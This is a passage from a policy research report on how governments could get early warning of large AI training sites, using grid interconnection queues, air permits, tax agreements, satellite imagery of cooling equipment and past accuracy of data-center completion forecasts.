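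Outsiders see even less in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM's queue for power plants held 811 projects totaling 220 GW in April 2026, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*, but PJM has had no central queue for large electricity users. Local utilities and transmission owners handle those users' requests to connect. PJM (2025) urged federal regulators to weigh the pros and cons before ordering grid operators to set up a central queue.

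PJM publishes a forecast, cited in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. This forecast is not comparable with the 474 GW in Texas, which is the amount developers have requested. Two industry groups told the regulators that PJM may host as much as 70 percent of future American data center development.

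### Federal rules

In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to consider common rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, according to FERC's page on the proposal. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing rules or change them within 60 days. FERC wants them to address, among other things, how they study large loads, who pays for upgrades, and what service to offer customers who can cut their consumption when power is short.

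These orders don't change any grid operator's rules by themselves, as the law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. They don't cover Texas, because ERCOT is not one of the six grid operators that received them.

PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) outlined a plan to let all large loads connect, on the condition that those without enough power supply of their own might have to cut back first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of it in October. The plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. A federal data center register based on grid connections could face the same objection about state jurisdiction.

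The grid operators filed new proposals with FERC on 16 November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM's proposal would have it study large loads and power plants together in a single year-long review. If FERC accepts it, PJM would for the first time have large-load requests from its whole region in one place. This would help early warning even if the list stayed confidential, because a government could ask one organization instead of dozens of utilities.

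FERC's suggested threshold for a large load is low enough to help identify sites for large training runs. The definition covers new commercial or industrial customers that draw at least 50 MW at a single site, connect at more than 69 kilovolts and don't share their connection with a power plant. The 100,000 H100e behind Grok 4 would need about 113 MW, assuming Abilene's ratio of chips to power and Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other overhead. That is above both FERC's threshold and the 75 MW threshold used in Texas. Chips with 1.5 times the computing power per watt would reduce such a site's demand to about 75 MW, but by then the largest runs will need far more than 100,000 H100e.

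Ireland filters requests much more strictly. Data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and its energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new ones must have generation or storage on site or nearby to match the demand their developers request. A speculator who holds only an option on land can't easily meet that condition. Remaining applicants also have to plan a power plant or a very large battery, which needs its own permits and gives the authorities another way to track the project.

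### How 446 GW becomes 6

ERCOT's report for April 2026, as cited by Data Center Frontier, shows that few of the megawatts requested in Texas were close to operation.

| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's requirements, not yet approved to energize | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
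| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **445.8** | **100%** |

Most of these requests are too new for anyone to have built the site, so the last line does not show a completion rate of 1.3 percent. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Roughly half of the April total was therefore less than six months old.

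An older queue makes a fairer comparison. lli-radar finds that the total has grown about 11.5-fold since 2022, which implies about 38 GW then. By April 2026, ERCOT had approved about 9 GW to energize, including sites already operating. Even if all of it came from the 2022 queue, only about a quarter of that queue had been approved about four years later. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 9 GW must come from later requests. Some of the slower projects from 2022 may still get built.

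The figure for operating sites can rise without any new approval. lli-radar gives 3.9 GW for March and 5.9 GW for April, while the total with approval barely changed. ERCOT counts each operating site at the highest consumption it has ever recorded there, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), so a campus can raise the figure as it fills with servers.

Batch Zero removed a large part of the queue in a few weeks. By 28 July, ERCOT had sorted 688 projects totaling about 498 GW. It excluded 315 projects (274 GW) because they had no qualifying study and another 47 (20 GW) because nobody had submitted a dynamic model. These two fairly basic technical requirements eliminated 59 percent of the capacity, leaving 326 projects with about 205 GW.

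Even 205 GW is far more than Texas can supply soon. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. If it added 23 GW every year and gave all of it to these projects, reaching 205 GW would take about nine years.

Chip supply also gives a government reason to be confident that most of the Texas queue is surplus, without examining individual applications. At Abilene's ratio, the data centers in the full 474 GW queue would hold about 375 million H100e. The cautious ceiling for world production derived from TSMC's packaging capacity was 47 to 61 million a year, so filling those data centers would take the whole world's output for six to eight years.

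Contracts are a better guide to future demand than connection requests. AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, 88 percent of it for data centers, including cryptocurrency miners. AEP still warns that the timing depends on available resources.

### Speculators, duplicates and shell companies

Many requests come from speculators who hope to sell a site with a place in line. Others are duplicates, because a company that wants one campus may ask several utilities and take the first good offer. WBAP's *Oncor Eyes Bigger Texas Grid Buildout* (2026) reports that the utility Oncor had 293 GW of data center requests in November 2026. That was more than 60 percent of what ERCOT was tracking for the whole state in June. Outsiders can't subtract the duplicates because the totals don't identify the projects.

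Financial security should discourage some of this, but it won't stop a well-funded speculator. At $50,000 per megawatt, a 1 GW campus requires $50 million in security. The Abilene campus, which is about that size, cost an estimated $31.2 billion, so the security is less than 0.2 percent of what a serious developer would spend.

The name on an application may also reveal little about who is behind the project. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, partly to keep land prices from rising when a well-known buyer appears. The grid operator knows more than the public, because a developer in Batch Zero who relies on an affiliate to qualify has to file a signed form identifying that affiliate.

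In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state's grid connection queue and warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they didn't disclose their ownership and finances (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The audit shows that a government can demand this information. It also suggests that collecting it for a whole queue takes about four months, which would count toward the response time.

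Even when a data center's owner is known, its electricity may be used to train AI models, answer users' questions, run ordinary cloud services or mine cryptocurrency. The best evidence of its use is the agreements with end users that ERCOT can ask for, because a contract with a leading AI developer makes large-scale AI work very likely. But the user can change after construction has begun, as the tenant did at Abilene.

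Disputes sometimes make confidential projects public. In August 2026 Utility Dive reported that Microsoft was contesting the terms of service for its planned data centers in Wisconsin in public filings at FERC. Such cases give good information about one site, but a regulator can't rely on disputes arising.

### How much notice a request gives

Grid connection requests arrive early. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that when ERCOT reviewed its queue in October 2025, the queue had 80 requests for more than 1 GW each, and most projects in it were planned to start by the second quarter of 2028. Those that keep to their plans would give up to two years and eight months of notice.

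How much warning a government gets depends on which records it can see. Suppose a Batch Zero project needs a new allocation and receives one for the start of 2028. ERCOT sent its provisional classifications to the utilities on 3 September 2026 (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). An official who could read the file that day and recognized the project as an AI site would have 16 months of notice. If the response takes nine months, as in the earlier invented case, seven months of usable warning remain. An analyst who sees only the published totals would not learn of the project until a permit appeared or the site was cleared.

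The projects most likely to be built give less warning. The 150 projects, totaling 65 GW, that ERCOT provisionally counted as base load in July had the most advanced studies and may connect before 2028. A government that waited for the request to energize would have little doubt that the project was going ahead, but by then the building would be nearly ready and the chips might be on site.

Acting early on weak evidence seems the better choice for a government with access to the applications. If a quarter of the 80 largest projects went ahead, officials would inquire about four projects for every one that gets built, but writing to 80 developers is little work for an extra year of notice. The inquiries would still miss companies that avoid the queue by generating their own power or taking over another business's existing connection.

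## Construction sites, permits and satellite images

Even a company that stays out of the grid queue has to apply for local permits and build on land that anyone can photograph from above. Over one to three years, the site goes from bare soil to a steel frame, a roof and rows of cooling equipment. Outsiders can get most of this evidence more easily than the grid operators' files. They can often learn a project's size early from permits and follow construction through images, but it is much harder to find out who will use the chips.

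### From cleared land to running chips

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* divides construction into stages visible from above, from site clearing to commissioning, the final tests before a building opens. The table lists the documents and images that can reveal each of the main stages. Its last column comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a timeline of a Google campus in Nebraska with three buildings in operation.

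| Stage | Documents | Satellite images | Months before opening at Omaha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | deed, tax agreement | nothing | more than 28 |
| Clearing | permits for site work | bare soil | 28 |
| Foundations | building permit and plans | slabs, sometimes the layout of the racks | 20 |
| Steel frame, start of the roof | company announcements | frame, first roof panels | 15 |
| Finished roof | company announcements | closed building | 6–8 |
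| Cooling, generators, substation | air and water permits, utility plans | fans, rows of generators, transformers | 4–8 |
| Fitting out with racks | company statements | very little | up to 8 |
| Operation | company statements | water vapor, moving fans, heat | 0 |

The months come from different buildings on the campus because the dates for each one are incomplete. They also depend on opening dates that Epoch AI inferred from outside. It concluded that the first building was running because the roof had been finished for six months and everything around it looked complete. The inferred dates could easily be off by a few months.

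Analysts can spot cleared land well before a data center is finished, but at that stage the site looks the same as one for a warehouse. Epoch AI tells the two apart by looking for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

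At Omaha, the cooling equipment appeared four to eight months before opening. The government in the earlier hypothetical example needed nine months to respond, so if it had waited for this equipment to appear, it would have been too late even with eight months' notice.

The last stage is the hardest to follow. Images of the foundations sometimes show where the rows of racks will go, but the roof then hides everything inside. Epoch AI therefore assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Its dates for Omaha imply six and eight months for the first two buildings, while for one building in China it allows three months after the structure is complete. Epoch AI also points out that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers are online.

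### What permits reveal

A large data center in the United States usually needs building, water and air permits, and many local governments put the permit documents online. The air permit is often the most informative, because nearly every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and they pollute when they run. Epoch AI uses these documents to find the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and the blueprints.

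Generator permits can also reveal sites that nobody has announced. According to *American Data Centers* (2025), Business Insider collected these permits from every state and found 1,240 data centers. A government could do the same and keep the list up to date. Most of the sites would be unrelated to large training runs, since ordinary data centers need backup power too.

A first permit can badly understate the size of a project. In 2024 the developers of the Abilene campus got permission for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. A year later they applied for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Even at 3 MW each, a common size for large diesel units, the first 62 generators could have supported less than a fifth of the finished campus. Backup generators used to be a fair guide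 to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites.

Texas issued the first Abilene permits under rules meant for small polluters. These rules require no environmental study, public notice or comment period. Omaira Garcia, who lives next to the campus, learned about it only after construction had begun. Floodlight found that at least 38 Texas data centers had obtained such permits since 2024, for more than 2,100 backup generators. Over half of these data centers had estimated emissions just below the level that triggers a fuller review. The estimate for one near San Antonio was 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the threshold was 100.

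Garcia had no warning of the project, but a Texas official who regularly searched the state's own files could have learned of it in 2024 from the permits that reporters later found there. Virginia is similar. The campaign group Sierra Club complains in its survey *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026) that the state issued most of Amazon's generator permits almost entirely in secret. The group could still add up the emissions they allow, because the permits are available once issued. Weak notice rules therefore reduce warning less for a government that searches for permits itself than for neighbors and journalists.

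Federal changes may also make permits a later sign of construction. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) earlier reading of the Clean Air Act, a developer that needed a New Source Review permit, which covers new sources of air pollution, had to get it before starting construction. In September 2025 the agency issued guidance that lets developers put up foundations, steel and outer walls before they have the permit, but not the generators or the generators' foundations and pipes, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. The EPA proposed a similar rule in May 2026, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026).

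On Omaha's timetable, the latest date for such a permit would move from about 20 months before opening to somewhat more than 8. Most developers will probably still apply earlier, because a late permit could leave them with a finished building and no backup power.

In July, EPA (2026) proposed ending the minimum federal requirements for public participation in permits for smaller sources of air pollution, leaving the decision to states and local agencies. The public might then lose notices like the one Georgia posted in November 2025 about a data center in Covington. Rives (2026), in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*, reports that this notice prompted a local group to investigate. The following June, the group's president photographed construction at the site, and a drone flight then showed gas generators being installed without a permit. The developer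 had also installed 36 of its 37 planned diesel generators without one. In July, the state ordered the gas generator company to stop work.

The Georgia notice was public about seven months before anyone photographed the site. However, an official who assumed that the companies would wait for their permits would have misjudged the schedule. A stalled application can also mislead. In Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne withdrew its application for more than 30 gas engines in May, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*. Common Dreams reports that thermal drone footage later showed 45 generators running at the site. Images and permits are therefore most useful together, as at xAI's Colossus, where aerial photographs revealed more turbines than the company had permission for.

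Local governments often reduce a developer's property taxes in return for a promised investment, and the amount promised in these tax agreements can also give a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI used one such agreement to study Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $12 billion in construction and another $26 billion in servers and networking. A promise to invest $6 billion would therefore suggest 500 MW if it covers only construction, or about 160 MW if it also covers servers and networking.

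### Confidentiality agreements and shell companies

Many developers require nondisclosure agreements from local governments and residents, Floodlight reports, so local officials may know much more about a project than they can say. A county can negotiate over roads, water and taxes for a campus while its residents don't know who it is for. The applicant may also be a company that exists only for that project, as with grid requests.

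To deal with unfamiliar names, Business Insider traced each permit applicant to its parent company. This can identify a building's owner but not a tenant, who has no reason to appear on a generator permit. Even at the Omaha site, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative."

Developers have more reason for secrecy than they did a few years ago. Local opposition disrupted 75 data center projects worth an estimated $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures that Rives cites. A developer who expects a fight will want to reveal as little as possible until construction starts.

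A confidentiality agreement would hinder a national regulator less, because such agreements normally allow disclosures that the law requires. A regulator with the legal power to demand the user's name could get it from the developer or the county.

### From cooling fans to computing power

Once an analyst has found a site, the cooling equipment is the best outside measure of its size. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

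**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. Cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power, and the overhead should be slightly more than 1.

One building at Google's Omaha campus has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

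144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, which is close for a measurement from a photograph. But 212 MW is the towers' rated capacity, not the power that the chips draw. With an overhead of 1.1, the formula would give about 191 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at Omaha. The overhead would have to be about 2.7 to explain the difference. Perhaps Google installed spare towers, or Epoch gave more weight to other evidence. The permit therefore supports estimating cooling capacity from the fans, but not estimating IT power from cooling capacity.

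In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch adjusted the model partly to fit the same data. Epoch more cautiously estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a building estimated at 79 MW, that means a range of 56 to 111 MW.

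Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The error was easy to catch because it was so large, but one that only doubled the estimate for an ordinary building might have looked plausible.

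Some buildings' cooling equipment isn't visible from above. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, so this part of the method fails for one of the largest builders. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

For important sites, Epoch compares several kinds of evidence. Figures for facility power per building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW across six sources, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Substations can also serve as a check. At Colossus, the local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred from satellite images that another of about the same size would also supply 150 MW. The utility's statements agreed with this estimate.

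To get from power to chips, Epoch AI calculates

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the two together come to about 1.74. At Abilene, with chips rated at 1,200 watts, the result is

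824,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 395,000 chips.

Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100e, for a total of roughly 990,000, close to Epoch's figure of 1,019,000. This is not an independent test of the method, because Crusoe published information on both the power and the number of chips. Epoch calculates H100e by comparing chips at 8-bit precision, which it believes most frontier training runs use. An H100 performs just under 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, about twice its speed with 16-bit numbers.

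At most sites nobody publishes the type of chip. Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened, and this inference can affect the compute estimate more than the power estimate does. Epoch attributes 79 MW to each of the three running buildings at Omaha, but it estimates that the first has 40,000 H100e and the third 111,000, because Google's newer chips do more with the same power. A regulator who knew a building's power exactly but not its chips could still be wrong about its compute by a factor of almost three.

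Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that ordinary images don't show the chips but thinks broad estimates of capacity are possible. Epoch's results have since weakened the objection about power use. Heim and Pilz are still right about chip types, for which analysts rely on sales data and company statements.

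### Finding a site and following it

Epoch often learns of a site from text before it looks at satellite images. It first heard of Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, from *The New York Times*. Its researchers then looked at satellite images of the county and found a large area of cleared land and buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Epoch sometimes finds one site while looking for another. Its search for Meta's Prometheus buildings in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

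The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following known sites than for finding unknown ones. Even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to identify without knowing where to look. Recent high-resolution images are also expensive, starting at around $15 per square kilometer, and a single picture costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. A monthly picture of 100 known sites at $1,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year. One pass over the contiguous United States would cost more than $100 million, not counting the work of examining the images.

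The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days when clouds don't interfere. At ten meters per pixel, the images show cleared land and new buildings, but they aren't sharp enough to count cooling fans. To reduce costs, a government could use them to monitor places where a permit or news report has suggested a data center, then buy sharper images of anything that changes.

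The federation's case study of Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows how this works at a known site. The data center company Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each there, about 100 MW in all. An image from May 2024 shows only fenced construction yards and some storage units, which would have given a viewer no reason to think of AI. Khazna announced the project on 15 October 2024 and said that construction had begun. A free satellite image from the previous day confirms that it had.

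Six months later, on 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," as the federation's analyst acknowledges, but its first schedule was too optimistic. It originally promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026, more than a year later.

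A regulator who believed Khazna's first schedule would have had more time than expected. That error is safer than expecting a later date than the real one, though it might lead a government to send inspectors before the hall is finished. One company's optimistic schedule doesn't show that announced dates are usually too early, and a company that wanted to avoid attention might prefer to announce late or not at all.

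Known sites still account for only part of the world's AI compute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map covered about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the exact world total. In late November, the map had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

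For early warning, the 46 percent could understate or overstate Epoch's coverage. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably found a larger share of the sites where a frontier run could happen than of all AI compute. But the figure measures chips already in operation, and a regulator needs to know what share of future sites Epoch has found. Epoch doesn't publish an estimate of that share, and it leaves out projects it thinks are unlikely to be completed.

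### Horinger, a site without public permits

In much of the world, analysts have fewer documents to work with. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, mainly through satellite images and company statements. Builders cleared its three zones in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and images show that the project displaced villages.

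The three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so the buildings alone don't show which ones are for AI. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the others. In the other two zones, they counted four finished buildings with dense cooling and estimated 286 MW of IT power capacity.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts." A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed these signs.

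Cooling towers indicate how much computing equipment a building can hold, but not how much is installed. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Cottier and Bye therefore multiply the capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, which gives 170 MW for the three running buildings. From Huawei's chip sales four months before each building opened, they infer about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

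A regulator could not tell from this estimate whether Horinger exceeded a reporting threshold of 100,000 H100e, but the estimate is good enough for comparing countries. Horinger had about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even at the top of the interval it would be only about an eighth as large. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, which puts Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle and reduces Horinger to about 5.5 percent of its compute.

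Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha draw partly on regulatory filings, but its estimates for Horinger don't. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another large site in Inner Mongolia, estimates power and compute without filings or company disclosures, and identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible owner of the chips. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The
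 paper points out that the largest tenant doesn't file American-style annual reports, several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese.

But Chinese sites do leave some written records. Everlyn and her co-authors at SemiAnalysis have mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China, so patient researchers who read Chinese can evidently find a great deal. At Horinger, a local government announced that one building had finished its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI used that date to estimate that the building would open three months later, on 22 December.

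Three months' notice is much less than an American air permit can give. Satellite images of Horinger offer longer notice, but only to someone who knew early on what the site was for. The land was clear 20 months before the first building opened in June 2025, and an image from three and a half months before the opening shows the finished building with its cooling towers in place. Cottier and Bye published their study in November 2026, when the first building had been running for 17 months.

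## How accurate forecasts of completion dates have been

A government that finds out about a planned data center also needs to know when the first chips will run there. The easiest date to find is the one the developer announces, but developers often miss it. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, expected that 30 to 50 percent of the world's large data center capacity due in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. It based this partly on 2025, when 26 percent of 110 projects were late, according to Latitude Media. Another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

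Sightline counted at least 16 GW of data center capacity due in 2026, across about 140 projects. In February, only 5 GW of it was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a large site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. If those figures are right, that 11 GW, or 69 percent of the total, could open in 2026 only if developers built much faster than usual. Sightline's forecast is therefore more optimistic than its own figures imply. Sightline may have missed construction already under way on some of the 11 GW, which could explain the difference.

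### Which projects to count

SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline missed much of the data center capacity under construction. On 1 April 2026, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures showing that about 12 GW was due in the United States that year and 5 GW was under construction. Other news outlets turned this into a claim that half of the country's planned data centers had been canceled or delayed, though Sightline had counted only nine cancellations among 777 projects. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied for SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

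SemiAnalysis argues that most of the supposedly late capacity never had a realistic date in 2026. For example, the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas. It planned to open only 50 MW in 2026, but some public estimates listed the whole 1.2 GW for that year. SemiAnalysis puts such early projects in 2028 or later, so they can't show up as delays in its 2026 forecast. Over six months, that forecast changed by about 1 percent for data centers that North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that developers rent out.

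SynMax, a company that tracks construction by satellite, estimated in spring 2026 that about 40 percent of American data center projects due that year would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. One of them is a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.

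OpenAI and Oracle both denied that their projects were late. Epoch AI's data from around June support SynMax's account, since they show the first capacity at Shackelford arriving at the start of 2027. Both sides could be right if the companies were working to an internal schedule that differed from the public one.

Much of the disagreement between the three firms comes from what they count. Sightline starts from announced projects, many of them by inexperienced developers. It agrees with SemiAnalysis that newer companies are late most often. For a regulator interested in the largest training runs, the record of the big cloud companies matters more than the average, but Shackelford shows that a leading AI developer can depend on a site that falls behind schedule.

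All three firms sell such data and have an interest in finding fault with other sources. SynMax concludes that satellite observation is better than permits and press releases, and SemiAnalysis refers readers to its paid forecasts. Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the estimate of 30 to 50 percent to the firm Currence, but the underlying numbers are the same as Sightline's, including the count of 777 projects. The investment bank Jefferies may offer a more independent check. It found in June that builders had started only about half of the American capacity due in 2026, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026).

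### 21 GW or 14 to 16

The firms' forecasts for the whole year are easier to test. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* attributes the forecast of 21 GW of new American capacity in 2026 to SemiAnalysis and IIR Energy, a data firm that works with SynMax. SynMax objects that projects totaling about 2 GW had not even cleared land, and excluding them would leave 19 GW. It reaches 14 to 16 GW by assuming that several more gigawatts won't finish faster than similar projects did in the past. That assumption is plausible but depends on SynMax's own model.

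There is no final count for 2026 yet. The closest is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, a test of the company's own product. It starts from IIR's list, as of 8 September 2025, of 168 projects totaling 11 GW and due by the end of June 2026. Only half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, came online on time. But about 10 GW opened in all, because projects not on the September list added another 5.3 GW.

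If all of this capacity opened after the list was made, the pace was about 1 GW a month, or 6 GW for the first half of 2026. Builders would then have to open 1.3 to 1.7 GW a month in the second half to reach 14 to 16 GW for the year, or 2.5 GW a month to reach 21 GW. The lower forecast looks more likely, though the firm that made it also produced the count.

The September list would have misled a government that accepted every date on it. Officials would have expected 11 GW, which was about the right total, but half of it would have been at the wrong sites. Halving the list to allow for delays would have given them the right figure for the listed projects, but they would have missed an equal amount of capacity elsewhere.

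### A test of five forecasts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) makes it possible to test how well an outsider can predict when a particular site will open, which national totals don't show. On 4 November 2025, it gave the month when each of five sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power. All five were already under construction, and Epoch worked from satellite images and permits.

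The table compares those forecasts with Epoch's later data. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon's site and 1.4 for the others, with 147 MW per building used for Abilene.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later data on IT power | Facility power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW on 23 March 2026 | 1,092 MW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW on 15 June 2026 | 1,324 MW | 4 months |
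| Fayetteville | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW on 14 June 2026 | 890 MW | not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 740 MW expected on 15 January 2027 | 1,036 MW | about 8 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW estimated for 1 November 2026 | 1,176 MW | 4 months |

None of the five sites was early. Epoch was forecasting only two to eight months ahead, so an error of a few months is large. If the expected time is measured from the day of the forecast to the middle of the predicted month, Abilene took 1.4 times as long as expected, New Carlisle 1.9 times and Colossus 2 about 2.2 times.

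Fayetteville may never have been a 1 GW site. Epoch AI had called it borderline, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now projects no growth beyond 636 MW. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

Part of the delay at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch removed six buildings in April 2026 after an industry expert said they were not AI buildings. This reduced the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The completion date also depends on the conversion factor. If Meta's buildings are as efficient as Amazon's, Prometheus will not reach 1 GW of facility power until July 2027.

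Another weakness of the test is that most of the later dates are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* infers the March date from how long earlier buildings at the site took. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has one entry for 6 April, when the site was well below 1 GW, and the next for 15 June, so the site could have passed 1 GW at any time in between. At Abilene, Oracle confirmed in September that six of the eight buildings were ready, but Epoch estimated the date for the last two. A delay could therefore be a month or two shorter than it appears, but the forecasts would still be inaccurate.

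### Buildings that look finished

SynMax reports that projects under construction are on schedule and that delays occur before construction begins. Epoch's five sites don't fit this well, because all five were under construction when the forecast was made. Several of them lost time at the very end, after the buildings looked complete from above.

At Fayetteville, one building had its roof and apparently all its cooling and power equipment by 13 February 2026. Epoch estimates that the building started operating four months later. At Abilene, Epoch had assumed in its data that the third and fourth buildings were running from 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch moved the date to late May.

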